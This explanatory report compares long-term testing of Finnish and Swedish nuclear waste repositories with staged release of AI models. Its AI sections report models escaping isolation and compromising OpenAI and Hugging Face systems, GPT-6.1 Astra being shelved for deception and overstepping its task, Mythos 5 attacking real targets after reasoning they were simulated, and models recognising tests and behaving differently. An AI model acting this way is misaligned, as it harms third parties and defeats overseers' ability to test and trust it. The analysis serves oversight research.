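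| Clay installation trials, Äspö | Crews can place clay around a hot canister | 90 days each | Full size; led SKB's engineers to propose another method | Building |
| DOMPLU, Äspö | A plug holds back water and clay | About 4 years | Became SKB's reference design | Building |
| POPLU, ONKALO | A plug without a thick clay seal is tight | About a month under pressure | Forerunner of Posiva's later plug | Building |
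| Rock classification, ONKALO | Geologists can tell good holes from bad | Not a timed test | Repository rock | Site, building |
| POSE, ONKALO | Rock around a hole withstands stress and heat | From 2010 | Site rock, but about 80 m shallower; narrower holes | Site, model |
| REPRO, ONKALO | Dissolved substances diffuse into the site's rock | From 2012 | Site rock, in narrow boreholes | Site, model |
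| FISST, ONKALO | All the barriers work together | Since 2018 | Full size, but with prototype machines | Building; model, with few readings public |
| Posiva's trial run | Crews and production machines can do the whole job | 5 months above ground; underground part to come | Production machines, no fuel | Building |

LOT ran longest but is among the tests that least resemble the repository, while the trial run, which resembles it most, has lasted only months. Nobody therefore has long-term data on the exact system that Posiva will bury. A test that has run for 20 years began with a design at least 20 years old, and engineers have changed the design since then, partly because of what they learned from other tests. A company could avoid this mismatch only by keeping its design unchanged for decades.

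### Why 0.02 per cent is the wrong figure

A 20-year test covers 0.02 per cent of 100,000 years, but that ratio is a poor measure of the test's value because the processes in a repository differ over time. Some of the important changes finish within decades, others take millennia, and a few may not start for tens of thousands of years.

Heat flow is the quickest of the processes to test. Heat takes roughly L²/D to spread a distance L, where D is the rock's heat diffusivity, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ square metres per second in granite-like rock. Heat from one canister reaches the next, 11 metres away, in about two and a half years, and a tunnel 25 metres away in about 13. The fuel's heat output falls by about half within several decades, so the clay beside a canister reaches its highest temperature early. A heated test lasting 10 or 20 years can follow most of that temperature rise, but not the part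 that heat from neighbouring tunnels would add.

Some holes wet too slowly for a test to cover the whole process. Twenty years would cover most of the wetting in a wet hole, but only one per cent of the time in a dry hole that takes 2,000 years to saturate. The Canister Retrieval Test avoided this problem only by adding water.

The distance a dissolved substance diffuses grows with the square root of time. A period of 100,000 years is 5,000 times as long as 20 years, but the substance gets only about 71 times as far. In principle, a 20-year test on clay 5 millimetres thick can therefore represent 100,000 years in the 35-centimetre buffer. This scaling works for diffusion through uniform clay but not for a crack, a badly filled gap or a fracture in the rock, because none of these shrinks in proportion with the sample.

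No test will include an ice sheet or a large earthquake at the site. Even a thousand-year test would hardly help, because the next ice sheet is probably tens of thousands of years away. Engineers can load a canister to 45 MPa in a press, or shear a model of one, within a day, but they can't test how big a future earthquake will be or what state the copper and clay will be in when it comes.

In a white paper on testing its rock models, SKB distinguishes between predictions for conditions similar to those in which modellers collected their data and predictions for conditions outside that range, such as glaciation. By that standard, forecasting how meltwater will move through Forsmark under an ice sheet goes much further beyond the data than forecasting next year's temperature in FISST, however well the model fits today's groundwater.

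### Dividing the damage by the years

At a steady corrosion rate of 0.5 micrometres a year, a canister's 50-millimetre copper shell would last 100,000 years, and at 0.05 it would last a million. Dividing the copper lost in a field test by the length of the test is not a reliable way to estimate the canister's lifetime. The small copper coupons in LOT illustrate the problem well because SKB lifted them after three different periods. The table uses the middle of each range of losses.

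| Time in the rock | Copper lost | Loss divided by years | Implied life of a 50 mm shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4–1.9 years | 3.7–4.8 µm | 2.6 µm a year | About 20,000 years |
| 6.1 years | 1.5–2.5 µm | 0.33 µm a year | About 150,000 years |
| 20 years | 1.0–1.1 µm | 0.05 µm a year | About 950,000 years |

The implied lifetime grows almost fiftyfold, mostly because the damage is divided by a longer exposure time. This is expected if most of the damage happens at the start and then nearly stops. For the hottest part of the pipe in parcel A3, the same calculation gives a life of only about 72,000 years, which would be alarming if a canister stayed that hot or the trapped air never ran out.

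The division can also make a canister look safer than it is. *Corrosion of copper in repository like field tests* (Johansson, 2019) describes SKB's assumption that leftover oxygen corrodes the copper first, then radiation from the fuel splits water molecules and causes a little more damage, and finally sulphide corrodes the copper slowly. If this sequence is right, LOT mostly measured the damage from oxygen and could not show how fast sulphide would corrode a canister that had lost its clay.

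A better calculation treats the loss after t years as a + rt, where a is the one-off damage from trapped air and r is the steady rate afterwards. A coupon that has lost 1 micrometre in 20 years is compatible with any r from zero, if trapped air caused all the damage, to 0.05 micrometres a year, if it caused none. Over 100,000 years, the steady loss would be between zero and 5 millimetres. Even the worst case leaves nine-tenths of the shell, which is a useful result, but only for average corrosion in conditions like those around the coupon.

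### Six good canisters

Installation tests raise a different problem because they involve so few canisters. In ONKALO, Posiva has put two heated canisters into FISST and encapsulated four more in the trial run. Even if all six turn out to have no defects, that would rule out only defect rates above about 39 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If a share p of all canisters is defective and defects occur independently, the chance that all six are good is (1 − p)⁶, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 39 per cent.

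A test of six canisters would probably miss a smaller defect rate. If 2 per cent of Finland's 3,300 canisters were defective, 66 defective canisters would be buried, and the test would still find nothing wrong about 89 per cent of the time. To rule out a rate above 2 per cent at the same confidence, Posiva would need 149 good canisters in a row, which would take about two and a half years at its planned maximum pace. The first five tunnels have room for about 180 canisters, and if all of them were good, the upper limit would fall to about 1.7 per cent.

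Posiva inspects every weld, so tests need to show how often inspectors miss a bad one. If 2 per cent of lids were bad and the inspection caught 95 per cent of those, about three bad canisters would get through instead of 66. The miss rate is much easier to test, because engineers can make faulty welds on purpose. If inspectors find all of 59 planted faults, a miss rate above 5 per cent is unlikely. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, though, and inspection can fail badly on a fault that nobody thought of, as it did with the cavity in the DOMPLU plug.

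Small tests are much better at finding common faults. If a flaw spoils half of all installations, six trials will miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. The failures at Äspö of the sheets meant to keep the clay dry were of this kind, and one or two holes were enough to reveal them. The calculations also assume that every canister has the same chance of a defect. A bad batch of copper or a rushed crew would break that assumption, and no number of carefully supervised early canisters would rule out either.

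### The dispute over validation

Because the tests are so short and involve so few canisters, the safety case has to rest on models. In the 1980s, agencies began to speak of "validated" models, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defined a validated model as a good representation of the processes in the real system. In *A Broad View of Model Validation*, Tsang (1989) told a symposium in Paris that the models used to assess a repository's safety needed validating.

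The American hydrologists Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, used case histories of an aquifer in South Dakota, salt beds in New Mexico and a valley in California to argue that adjusting a model until it fits the measurements doesn't single out one correct model, since others would fit as well. They called validation "a futile objective". A year later Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993), in *Ground-water models*, added that the public takes "validated" to mean correct, whatever caveats the modellers attach. The US Geological Survey told its staff to adopt the pair's vocabulary, such as "history matching", and noted in *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993) that the choice of words doesn't change how much confidence a model deserves.

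*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues on logical grounds that nobody can prove a statement about the world unless the system is closed, meaning that everything affecting the outcome is known. Rock is never closed in this sense, because modellers know its properties at only a few points and have to guess the rest. It is often unclear which assumption was wrong when a prediction fails, and a prediction may succeed because two errors cancelled out, as probably happened with the predicted inflow to the Äspö tunnel.

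A successful prediction also doesn't prove that a model is right, because a wrong model can match the same data. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that field tests, laboratory tests and natural analogues can only confirm a model to some degree. Confirmation grows with the number and variety of the tests. By that reasoning, SKB gained some confirmation by testing its models in rock unlike Forsmark's.

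They add that a good fit to the past may not last, because small errors can grow over time and the system itself can change. They cite a review of five cases in which hydrologists checked old groundwater forecasts. None of the five models had predicted the future accurately, and some had been fitted to records too short to show the natural range of conditions. Five is a small sample, but for a repository this is the most worrying part of their argument, because the safety case depends on forecasts that nobody will be able to check in the same way. Nordstrom (2012), in *Models, validation, and applied geochemistry*, makes the same point about predictions of repository leaks, which would take many millennia to confirm.

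The best-known reply came from the French hydrogeologist Ghislain de Marsily and two colleagues in 1992. *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* (Andréassian, 2023) recounts their argument that groundwater models rest on two foundations nobody seriously disputes: water is conserved, and it flows in proportion to the pressure gradient. The shape and properties of the rock remain uncertain, but modellers can test their assumptions about them by predicting data they have not yet used. The group did not claim certainty and said they would settle for "engineering confidence". They also argued that wrong inputs for future rainfall or pumping are not a fault in the flow model. This is a fair defence of an aquifer model, but it helps a safety case less, because a repository forecast has to get the future climate right as well as the flow.

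Carrera et al. (1993), who modelled a uranium tracer test on granite, accepted that classical validation was impossible. They proposed treating a model as a theory that tests can prove wrong but never right. They also saw that a comparison can make a good model look wrong, because its predictions will miss the measurements if the rock's properties are very uncertain.

SKB has since conceded most of the logical point. Its white paper accepts that finding the truth is out of reach and proposes "pragmatic validation", in which modellers state a model's purpose, decide beforehand how large an error they can tolerate, and test the model against that purpose. The paper cites the IAEA's current guidance, under which a repository model cannot be validated for conditions that cannot be observed. Confidence has to come from outside review and from tests of the separate processes. SKB also acknowledges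 past surprises. At the American repository in New Mexico, scientists thought that brine could not flow through the salt into the caverns until they saw it happen. At Yucca Mountain, a proposed site in Nevada, they had to rethink how water moves after finding traces of nuclear bomb tests in the exploratory tunnel. Both cases support excavating at a site before deciding whether to license it, as Finland did.

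A recent exercise shows how hard the pragmatic version is. Finsterle (2026), in *Evaluation of Task 10.2.2*, assessed four teams' predictions of the flow through a single fracture as a press squeezed it with up to 40 MPa. The teams had laser scans of the fracture's two surfaces, taken from a block of rock about 20 centimetres across, but did not see the measured flows until they had finished. Most models correctly showed the flow falling as the load rose, but overestimated the flow by a factor of ten to a thousand or more. Several teams then adjusted their models to fit the measurements, and Finsterle wants new tests of the adjusted models. None of the teams had said beforehand how much error would be acceptable, and their verdicts on their own models ranged from success to fundamental failure.

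Overestimating the water in the model is cautious when assessing a leak but not when assessing how the clay wets, because it makes a dry hole look wet.

Oreskes and colleagues say that nobody can verify a scientific hypothesis, but that argument would count equally against the models that engineers use for bridges. Engineers can check those models against many old bridges, but there are no old repositories. The objection also applies more strongly to some parts of KBS-3 than to others. Models of flow in rock have a poor record and depend on unmapped fractures, while diffusion through dense, factory-made clay is much closer to a closed system. The safety case is therefore stronger where it relies on intact clay and copper than where it depends on predicting how dilute water will travel through the rock and erode that clay.

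### Evidence from outside the tests

According to *The corrosion of radioactive waste disposal canisters based on in situ tests* (Diomidis and King, 2020), models that estimate how long a canister will last generally combine field tests with laboratory experiments and, for some metals, with analogues, which are similar materials that have been in the ground for a very long time.

Hallberg, Östlund and Wadsten (1987), in *A 17th Century Bronze Cannon as Analogue for Radioactive Waste Disposal*, used an old gun as a stand-in for a copper canister in clay. Three centuries is about 15 times as long as LOT but only 0.3 per cent of 100,000 years. The cannon was made of bronze, an alloy of copper and tin, rather than the pure copper of a canister, and it was not exposed to heat or radiation from fuel. Nobody measured its surroundings during that time, so researchers have to reconstruct how much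 oxygen and sulphide reached it. Surviving objects are also a biased sample, because those that corroded away cannot be studied.

Corrosion rates depend heavily on conditions. *Natural analogues*, a review of analogue studies, compiles rates for archaeological metal objects that range from 0.1 to 10 micrometres a year. Some of the objects had lain in sea water containing oxygen. At those rates a 50-millimetre wall would last anywhere from 5,000 to 500,000 years. The range is of little use until someone picks out the objects whose surroundings resemble a repository, and that choice requires the same theory of corrosion that the analogue was supposed to test.

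Natural copper deposits provide evidence over far longer periods than tests can. Marcos, Ahonen and colleagues (2011) studied one in Finland for this reason in *New Data on the Hyrkkölä Native Copper Mineralization*. Such a deposit is good evidence that copper metal can survive in bedrock for geological periods. It is weaker evidence about corrosion rates, because geologists find only the copper that remains and seldom know how much there was originally.

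**Accelerated tests** speed up a process by making conditions harsher. If all corrosion doubled with every 16 °C, as it did on the LOT pipes, 20 years at 90 °C would be equivalent to about 500 years at 15 °C, the temperature of the rock at Äspö, and 20 years at 130 °C to about 3,000 years. Heat alone therefore falls far short of simulating 100,000 years. The pattern may not even apply, because it partly reflects where oxygen could get in. Once the corrosion rate is limited by how fast sulphide diffuses through the clay, heating the metal makes much less difference.

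Laboratories can raise the sulphide concentration instead. If corrosion is proportional to the sulphide supplied, a year at a thousand times the natural level gives the same dose as a thousand years at the natural level. But strong solutions may cause damage that weak ones never would. SKB reports that some laboratory studies found microscopic cracks in stretched copper, but concludes that tension and sulphide together won't endanger the canister in repository conditions. SKB may well be right, but an alarming result from an accelerated test needs as much interpretation as a reassuring one.

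Bounding calculations set an upper limit on the damage. Suppose the groundwater holds 10⁻⁵ moles of sulphide per litre, more than ten times the level around LOT, and sulphide diffuses through the clay with a coefficient of 10⁻¹¹ square metres per second, a typical value for negatively charged ions in dense bentonite. The amount of sulphide crossing 35 centimetres of clay is the coefficient times the concentration divided by the thickness, or about 9 × 10⁻⁶ moles per square metre a year. Each sulphide ion corrodes two copper atoms, so the copper shell loses about 0.00013 micrometres a year, or 13 micrometres in 100,000 years. With a thousand times as much sulphide, the loss would be 13 millimetres, and the shell would still be watertight.

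The calculation is conservative because it assumes that groundwater replaces sulphide at the edge of the clay as fast as the copper uses it up. But its result is an upper limit only if the clay stays in place all around the copper and bacteria make no sulphide inside it. Field tests can check those two conditions for at least a few years, but not the corrosion rate itself, because 20 years at 0.00013 micrometres a year would remove less than a hundredth of a micrometre of copper, far too little to distinguish from the corrosion caused by trapped air.

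The American geologist Rodney Ewing wanted regulators to judge a series of independent barriers one by one, alongside the overall model, according to the University of Michigan's *Expert suggests way of assessing safety of nuclear waste disposal site*. This protects against an undetected error in a long chain of calculations. The barriers in KBS-3 are only partly independent, though, because groundwater conditions that differed from those predicted could weaken both the clay and the copper.

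### Deciding one step at a time

Since none of this evidence removes the uncertainty, the remaining option is to organise the project so that its owners can change course as they learn. In the United States, the Department of Energy asked the National Research Council how to do this for the planned repository at Yucca Mountain. The Council's report, *One Step at a Time* (2003), contrasts two ways of dividing a project into stages. In linear staging, the operator fixes the path and the end point in advance, and the stages are milestones for reviewing cost and schedule. In adaptive staging, what the operator learns at each stage helps determine the next one, and the end point can change too.

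A "Decision Point" separates each stage from the next. The operator gathers what it has learned and works out options for the next stage, including going back to an earlier one. It then updates the safety assessment for each option, publishes the findings, discusses them with the people affected, decides, and explains the decision. The committee's main reason for planning these reviews is to stop a series of small decisions, each reasonable by itself, from leading the project onto an unsound path. Work can continue during a review if all is going well. The committee also advised the department to start with a cautious design, build pilot and test facilities early, show that it could retrieve the waste, and keep enough surface storage to be able to wait.

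Finland has adopted much of this in practice, since Posiva must update its safety case within ten years and the fuel can stay in interim storage. Its approach is weaker on returning to an earlier stage, because none of the licence's main conditions requires Posiva to work out how it would do so, and each filled tunnel makes a return more expensive. Granting the licence before the underground trial also looks more like a milestone than a Decision Point, although STUK's final inspection could still serve as a Decision Point.

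The committee acknowledged that its proposal was untested. It cited research finding that adaptive management of natural resources had been more influential as an idea than as a practical way of learning about ecosystems. It also did not say how an operator should decide when to go back. That gap is serious because the company and the government will both have reasons to read an ambiguous result as a good one. Setting the criteria beforehand, as SKB's white paper recommends for models, would make that harder.

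At the ten-year review, Posiva could still change its methods for most of the canisters, but it will know hardly more about sulphide corrosion or the next ice age than it does today. According to the committee, a programme succeeds if it reaches enough technical and social agreement to start burying waste and then improves the work as it goes, but the repository's success can be confirmed only after thousands of years without a significant leak.

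## Staged release of AI models as a comparable case

AI companies also divide a risky decision into steps, though their steps take weeks or months instead of years. In a staged release, a company gives a new AI model to successively larger groups of users and decides between stages whether to continue. Like SKB and Posiva, it has to judge from a limited trial what will happen in conditions the trial did not include.

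OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any large run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for what it does. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The paper compares AI with nuclear power in general and does not make the comparison with waste repositories that follows.

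### GPT-2, released by size

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in email or mass-produce abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI released four versions over nine months, starting with the smallest, the one with the fewest parameters (the values a model learns in training).

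| 2019 | Parameters | Purpose of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Show how people used and misused a weak version |
| May | 355 million | The same, plus sample texts from all four versions, so that others could train people and software to spot machine-written text and could measure bias |
| August | 774 million | The same, with a six-month report on the findings so far |
| November | 1.5 billion | Full release, with an updated report |

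Between stages, OpenAI gave four research groups early access and watched public forums. Cornell University studied how easily the model's text fooled readers, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise the text after someone had trained the model further. On the forums, OpenAI found people discussing misuse, but they showed little technical skill and nobody seemed to be writing code for it.

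Solaiman and colleagues treat this as one reason for releasing the larger versions, but they admit that it is weak evidence about criminals or governments with substantial resources, who don't plan in public. Withholding the model was also becoming pointless, because students at two universities had replicated GPT-2 on their own and one group published its version.

The early stages also tested smaller models than the one OpenAI finally released, which had 12 times as many parameters as the smallest. The 40 per cent scale buffer test in ONKALO had a similar weakness, but engineers have a rule for how scale affects the wetting time of clay. No such rule predicts what people will do with a model 12 times larger. The Cornell group found that increasing model size brought diminishing returns in how well the text fooled readers, which is some evidence that results from the smaller versions carried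 over.

### The stages in 2026

Companies now usually release one model to a widening audience instead of releasing several sizes to everyone.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Can the company reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Its developers, in a closed computing environment | Yes, by stopping the run |
| Internal use | Employees | Yes |
| Selected partners | Vetted outside organisations | Yes, by ending their access |
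| General access | Anyone, through the company's servers | Yes, though not the effects of past use |
| Published weights | Anyone, on their own computers | No |

The last stage of a staged release is publishing the model's weights, the file of learned parameters. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Many companies stop before this stage, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their strongest models.

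OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from 18 November 2026, groups the company's precautions by stage, from research to internal deployment and then external deployment. Models train without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

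Internal use has become a serious test of AI models because employees give them long tasks and access to company systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added a 24-hour review before its staff could widely use Mythos Preview as an agent, meaning a model that carries out many steps on its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour emerged only after this review, in monitored internal use. Long tasks on a network are hard to test in a day. The institute concludes that staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation should matter more than tests before release. Anthropic rated the model's overall risk as very low, but higher than that of its earlier models.

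Some models stay at the stage of release to selected partners for months. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5.1, built for cybersecurity and life sciences, only to a set of American organisations in September 2026. Professionals who defend computer systems got access through one programme, and life scientists through another that Anthropic developed with the US government.

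A company does not always control when the last stage happens. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through its own service and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. The same paper estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

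### The model OpenAI held back

During the release of its Astra models in autumn 2026, OpenAI decided once not to proceed. The decision followed an accident in internal tests of the models' hacking ability, which were run with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models broke through the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

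On 18 August OpenAI tied the pace of its development to its safeguards. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the accident and early evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the company's highest cybersecurity rating. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) and Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

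On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" rating. *Path to Astra* rates a model "Critical" if, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards for release, and GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September.

An improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected it to be much better at working without human help. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its task without checking back. These faults matter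 most in a model that works alone, as the new version was meant to.

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own leadership decides whether to release a model, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that staff first write one report on whether the model has crossed a risk threshold and another on whether the safeguards work. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews both reports and recommends whether to release the model, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects that advice. OpenAI was already rewriting this framework when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

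The evidence came from OpenAI's internal tests, and the company explained its decision publicly without giving a measured rate of deception or a pass mark. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI set a pass mark before it saw the results. Still, OpenAI gave up the product a few weeks before its planned release, which is good evidence that its internal check can stop a release.

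### Could anyone else have stopped it?

OpenAI would not have needed any outside body's approval to release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI (2026) describes how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both mainly require developers to assess risks, document them and report incidents. The European Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model that breaks the EU's AI Act, but it does not license models before release.

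The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of a government department, tests leading models before and after release. According to Jones, it tested GPT-6 Astra the week OpenAI released it. But AISI depends on companies to submit their models, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their release, because officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). It lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing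 the model’s return*). An outside body can therefore intervene quickly, but the department used export controls, which control who gets a product, and did not regularly judge whether a model was safe enough to release.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases, and two months is longer than it had planned between versions. But it did not have to convince anyone outside the company that it had dealt with the deception, whereas Posiva can't put spent fuel underground until STUK has inspected the facility.

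### When the model can recognise a test

A language model's output depends on all the text it receives, and that text may contain signs of a test, such as an oddly convenient opportunity to misbehave or a company that doesn't exist. Unlike rock, a model can therefore behave differently because it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests *evaluation awareness*, and use *evaluation invariance* for behaviour that stays the same whether or not the model takes the situation for a test.

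In one test by the UK institute, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anthropic tried to measure how often models act on this suspicion, using tools that read their internal states. In its automated tests, awareness of being tested was linked to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of transcripts, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models, according to cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

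The post objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how awareness changed the model's behaviour, either in size or in direction. The objection is a strong one, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share a of the runs. It misbehaves at a rate s when it is suspicious and at a rate u when it isn't. The test then measures

a × s + (1 − a) × u

If a is 96 per cent, s is zero and u is 5 per cent, the test measures a misbehaviour rate of 0.2 per cent. Ordinary users would see misbehaviour close to 5 per cent of the time, about 25 times as often, because their requests rarely look like tests. More runs of the same test would only measure the 0.2 per cent more precisely. The evaluator has to study the runs in which the model didn't suspect a test, and there would be only about 20 of those in 500. If the model behaved well in all 20, that would rule out only values of u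 above about 14 per cent. Those 20 runs would also be an unusual sample, since something about them kept the model from suspecting a test.

The error can also go the other way, if a model behaves worse because it mistakes real people for simulated ones. In July 2026 AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the runs were independent, the underlying rate was probably between about 11 and 35 per cent. This rate comes from one hacking exercise without safeguards, so it is a poor guide to ordinary use.

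AISI's investigators repeated the exercise in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The investigators therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, since a developer could otherwise explain away almost any bad result.

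Bad results from testing an AI model are stronger evidence than good ones. The same is true of SKB's clay installation trials, but there the reason is that SKB has filled few holes, and it can reduce the uncertainty by filling more. More testing of an AI model doesn't remove the doubt about whether it would behave the same way outside the test.

### How the practices compare

SKB wrote down its predictions before it dug the Äspö tunnel. AI companies do something similar when they define a threshold such as "Critical" before a model reaches it, because a model can then be clearly above or below it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) looks more like a safety case. It divides the argument about dangerous behaviour into numbered claims, supports them with narrower ones, and lists limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. The claim that Anthropic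 has considered enough kinds of threat corresponds to the claim that a repository's list of processes is complete.

The report describes a risk as "low", an outcome as "somewhat unlikely", or harm as "likely to be mitigated". STUK's reviewers objected to such uncheckable words in Posiva's requirements, and the Swedish risk limit is a number. A developer could come closer to the practice at Äspö by recording, before internal use begins, how often it expects employees to catch the model exceeding its instructions in the first month, then publishing that forecast next to the actual count. An overall risk of catastrophe can't be checked this way, but neither can SKB's estimate of canister failures over a million years.

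A company that tests the final weights of an AI model is testing what every user will get, because all copies have identical weights. Posiva has to make and install each of 3,300 canisters separately, so a later canister could have a defect that the tested ones did not. However, a fault in an AI model is in every copy at once, whereas a bad weld affects one canister.

The setup around the model is less constant. Testers measure hacking ability without the safeguards that come with a general release, to see the worst the model can do. This is sensible, but measuring how well the safeguards hold takes a separate test. Results from a pre-release version apply to the final one only as far as the developer left the model unchanged, much as FISST's results apply only partly to Posiva's new clay.

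The largest difference is who decides. Before the repositories got their licences, STUK and the Swedish court could demand more evidence. For an AI model, the closest equivalent is a review by outside experts whom the company invites. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and that the company could have vetoed or redacted their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and their conclusions did not change. SKB could not veto or redact the international team's review of its 2011 safety case.

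*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests a stronger arrangement, in which a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors would decide who gets early access to a model. Under the usual arrangement, outside testers may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results, and the board would remove that pressure. It would choose the testers but not license the release, so it would still be weaker than STUK. OpenAI now asks governments to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release and to support independent assessments. Its *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) also proposes shared safety standards for all developers.

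Competition is one reason a shared rule matters more for AI. Posiva has no competitor, so it could wait for STUK without making anyone less safe. A company that holds back an AI model may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the public may be no safer if a competitor releases something similar a month later. This happened on a small scale when students replicated GPT-2.

Updates come much faster in AI. Posiva's licence gives it ten years to update its safety case. Anthropic publishes its risk reports under its own policy, and its August report lists changes since the previous one, including new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Frequent revision is appropriate for a technology that changes so quickly, but Anthropic can revise the limit as well as its argument that it stays within the limit, while Posiva can revise only the argument.

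The Institute for Security and Technology's call for recurrent authorisation comes closest to a safety case that changes during use. Permission that expires unless renewed would give a model something like the Decision Points that the US National Research Council recommended for Yucca Mountain. OpenAI's proposal for training would add such a point before any release, since developers would have to update their safety documents to continue a training run. Both proposals leave open who would refuse permission and on what evidence, which was also the weak point of the Council's plan.

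### Faster models, adaptable users and more data

An AI company doesn't need to predict how a model will behave over 100,000 years. If a successor replaces a model within half a year, a month of internal use covers a sizeable share of its working life, whereas the 20-year LOT experiment covered a tiny share of a canister's. But the evidence goes out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, planned its successor for October and released another model in November. If substantial research takes months, its results will often describe a model that most people have stopped using.

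Results from one model are also an unreliable guide to the next. AISI found that Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage about twice as often as the earlier Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to share the behaviour. Anthropic's August report argues partly from experience with earlier models, but warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Relying on earlier models resembles using Äspö data for Forsmark, except that the rock at Forsmark has stayed the same while SKB studied it.

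People who want to misuse a model also try one way round its safeguards after another and tell each other what works, whereas groundwater doesn't adapt to a repository's barriers. A low failure rate in the first week therefore doesn't establish the rate in the tenth. The officials who found ways past the safeguards of Anthropic's models did so within days. Developers can learn from these attempts and strengthen the safeguards during general access, but Posiva can hardly improve the clay in a tunnel it has already filled.

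AI's clearest advantage is the number of observations. The repository programmes have only a few heated canisters, whereas an AI developer can run thousands of tests in a day. The developer needs that many because models are used so often. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, its failure rate could still be up to about 0.3 per cent, or some 3,000 failures in a million uses.

Developers also have to search a large number of records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes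 how the company found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring, and a search this extensive would be impossible underground, but the transcripts came mostly from tests and training and do not show how customers use the models. The search's reliability depends on how often it would miss an incident. Someone could measure this by planting known incidents, as welding inspectors do with faulty welds.

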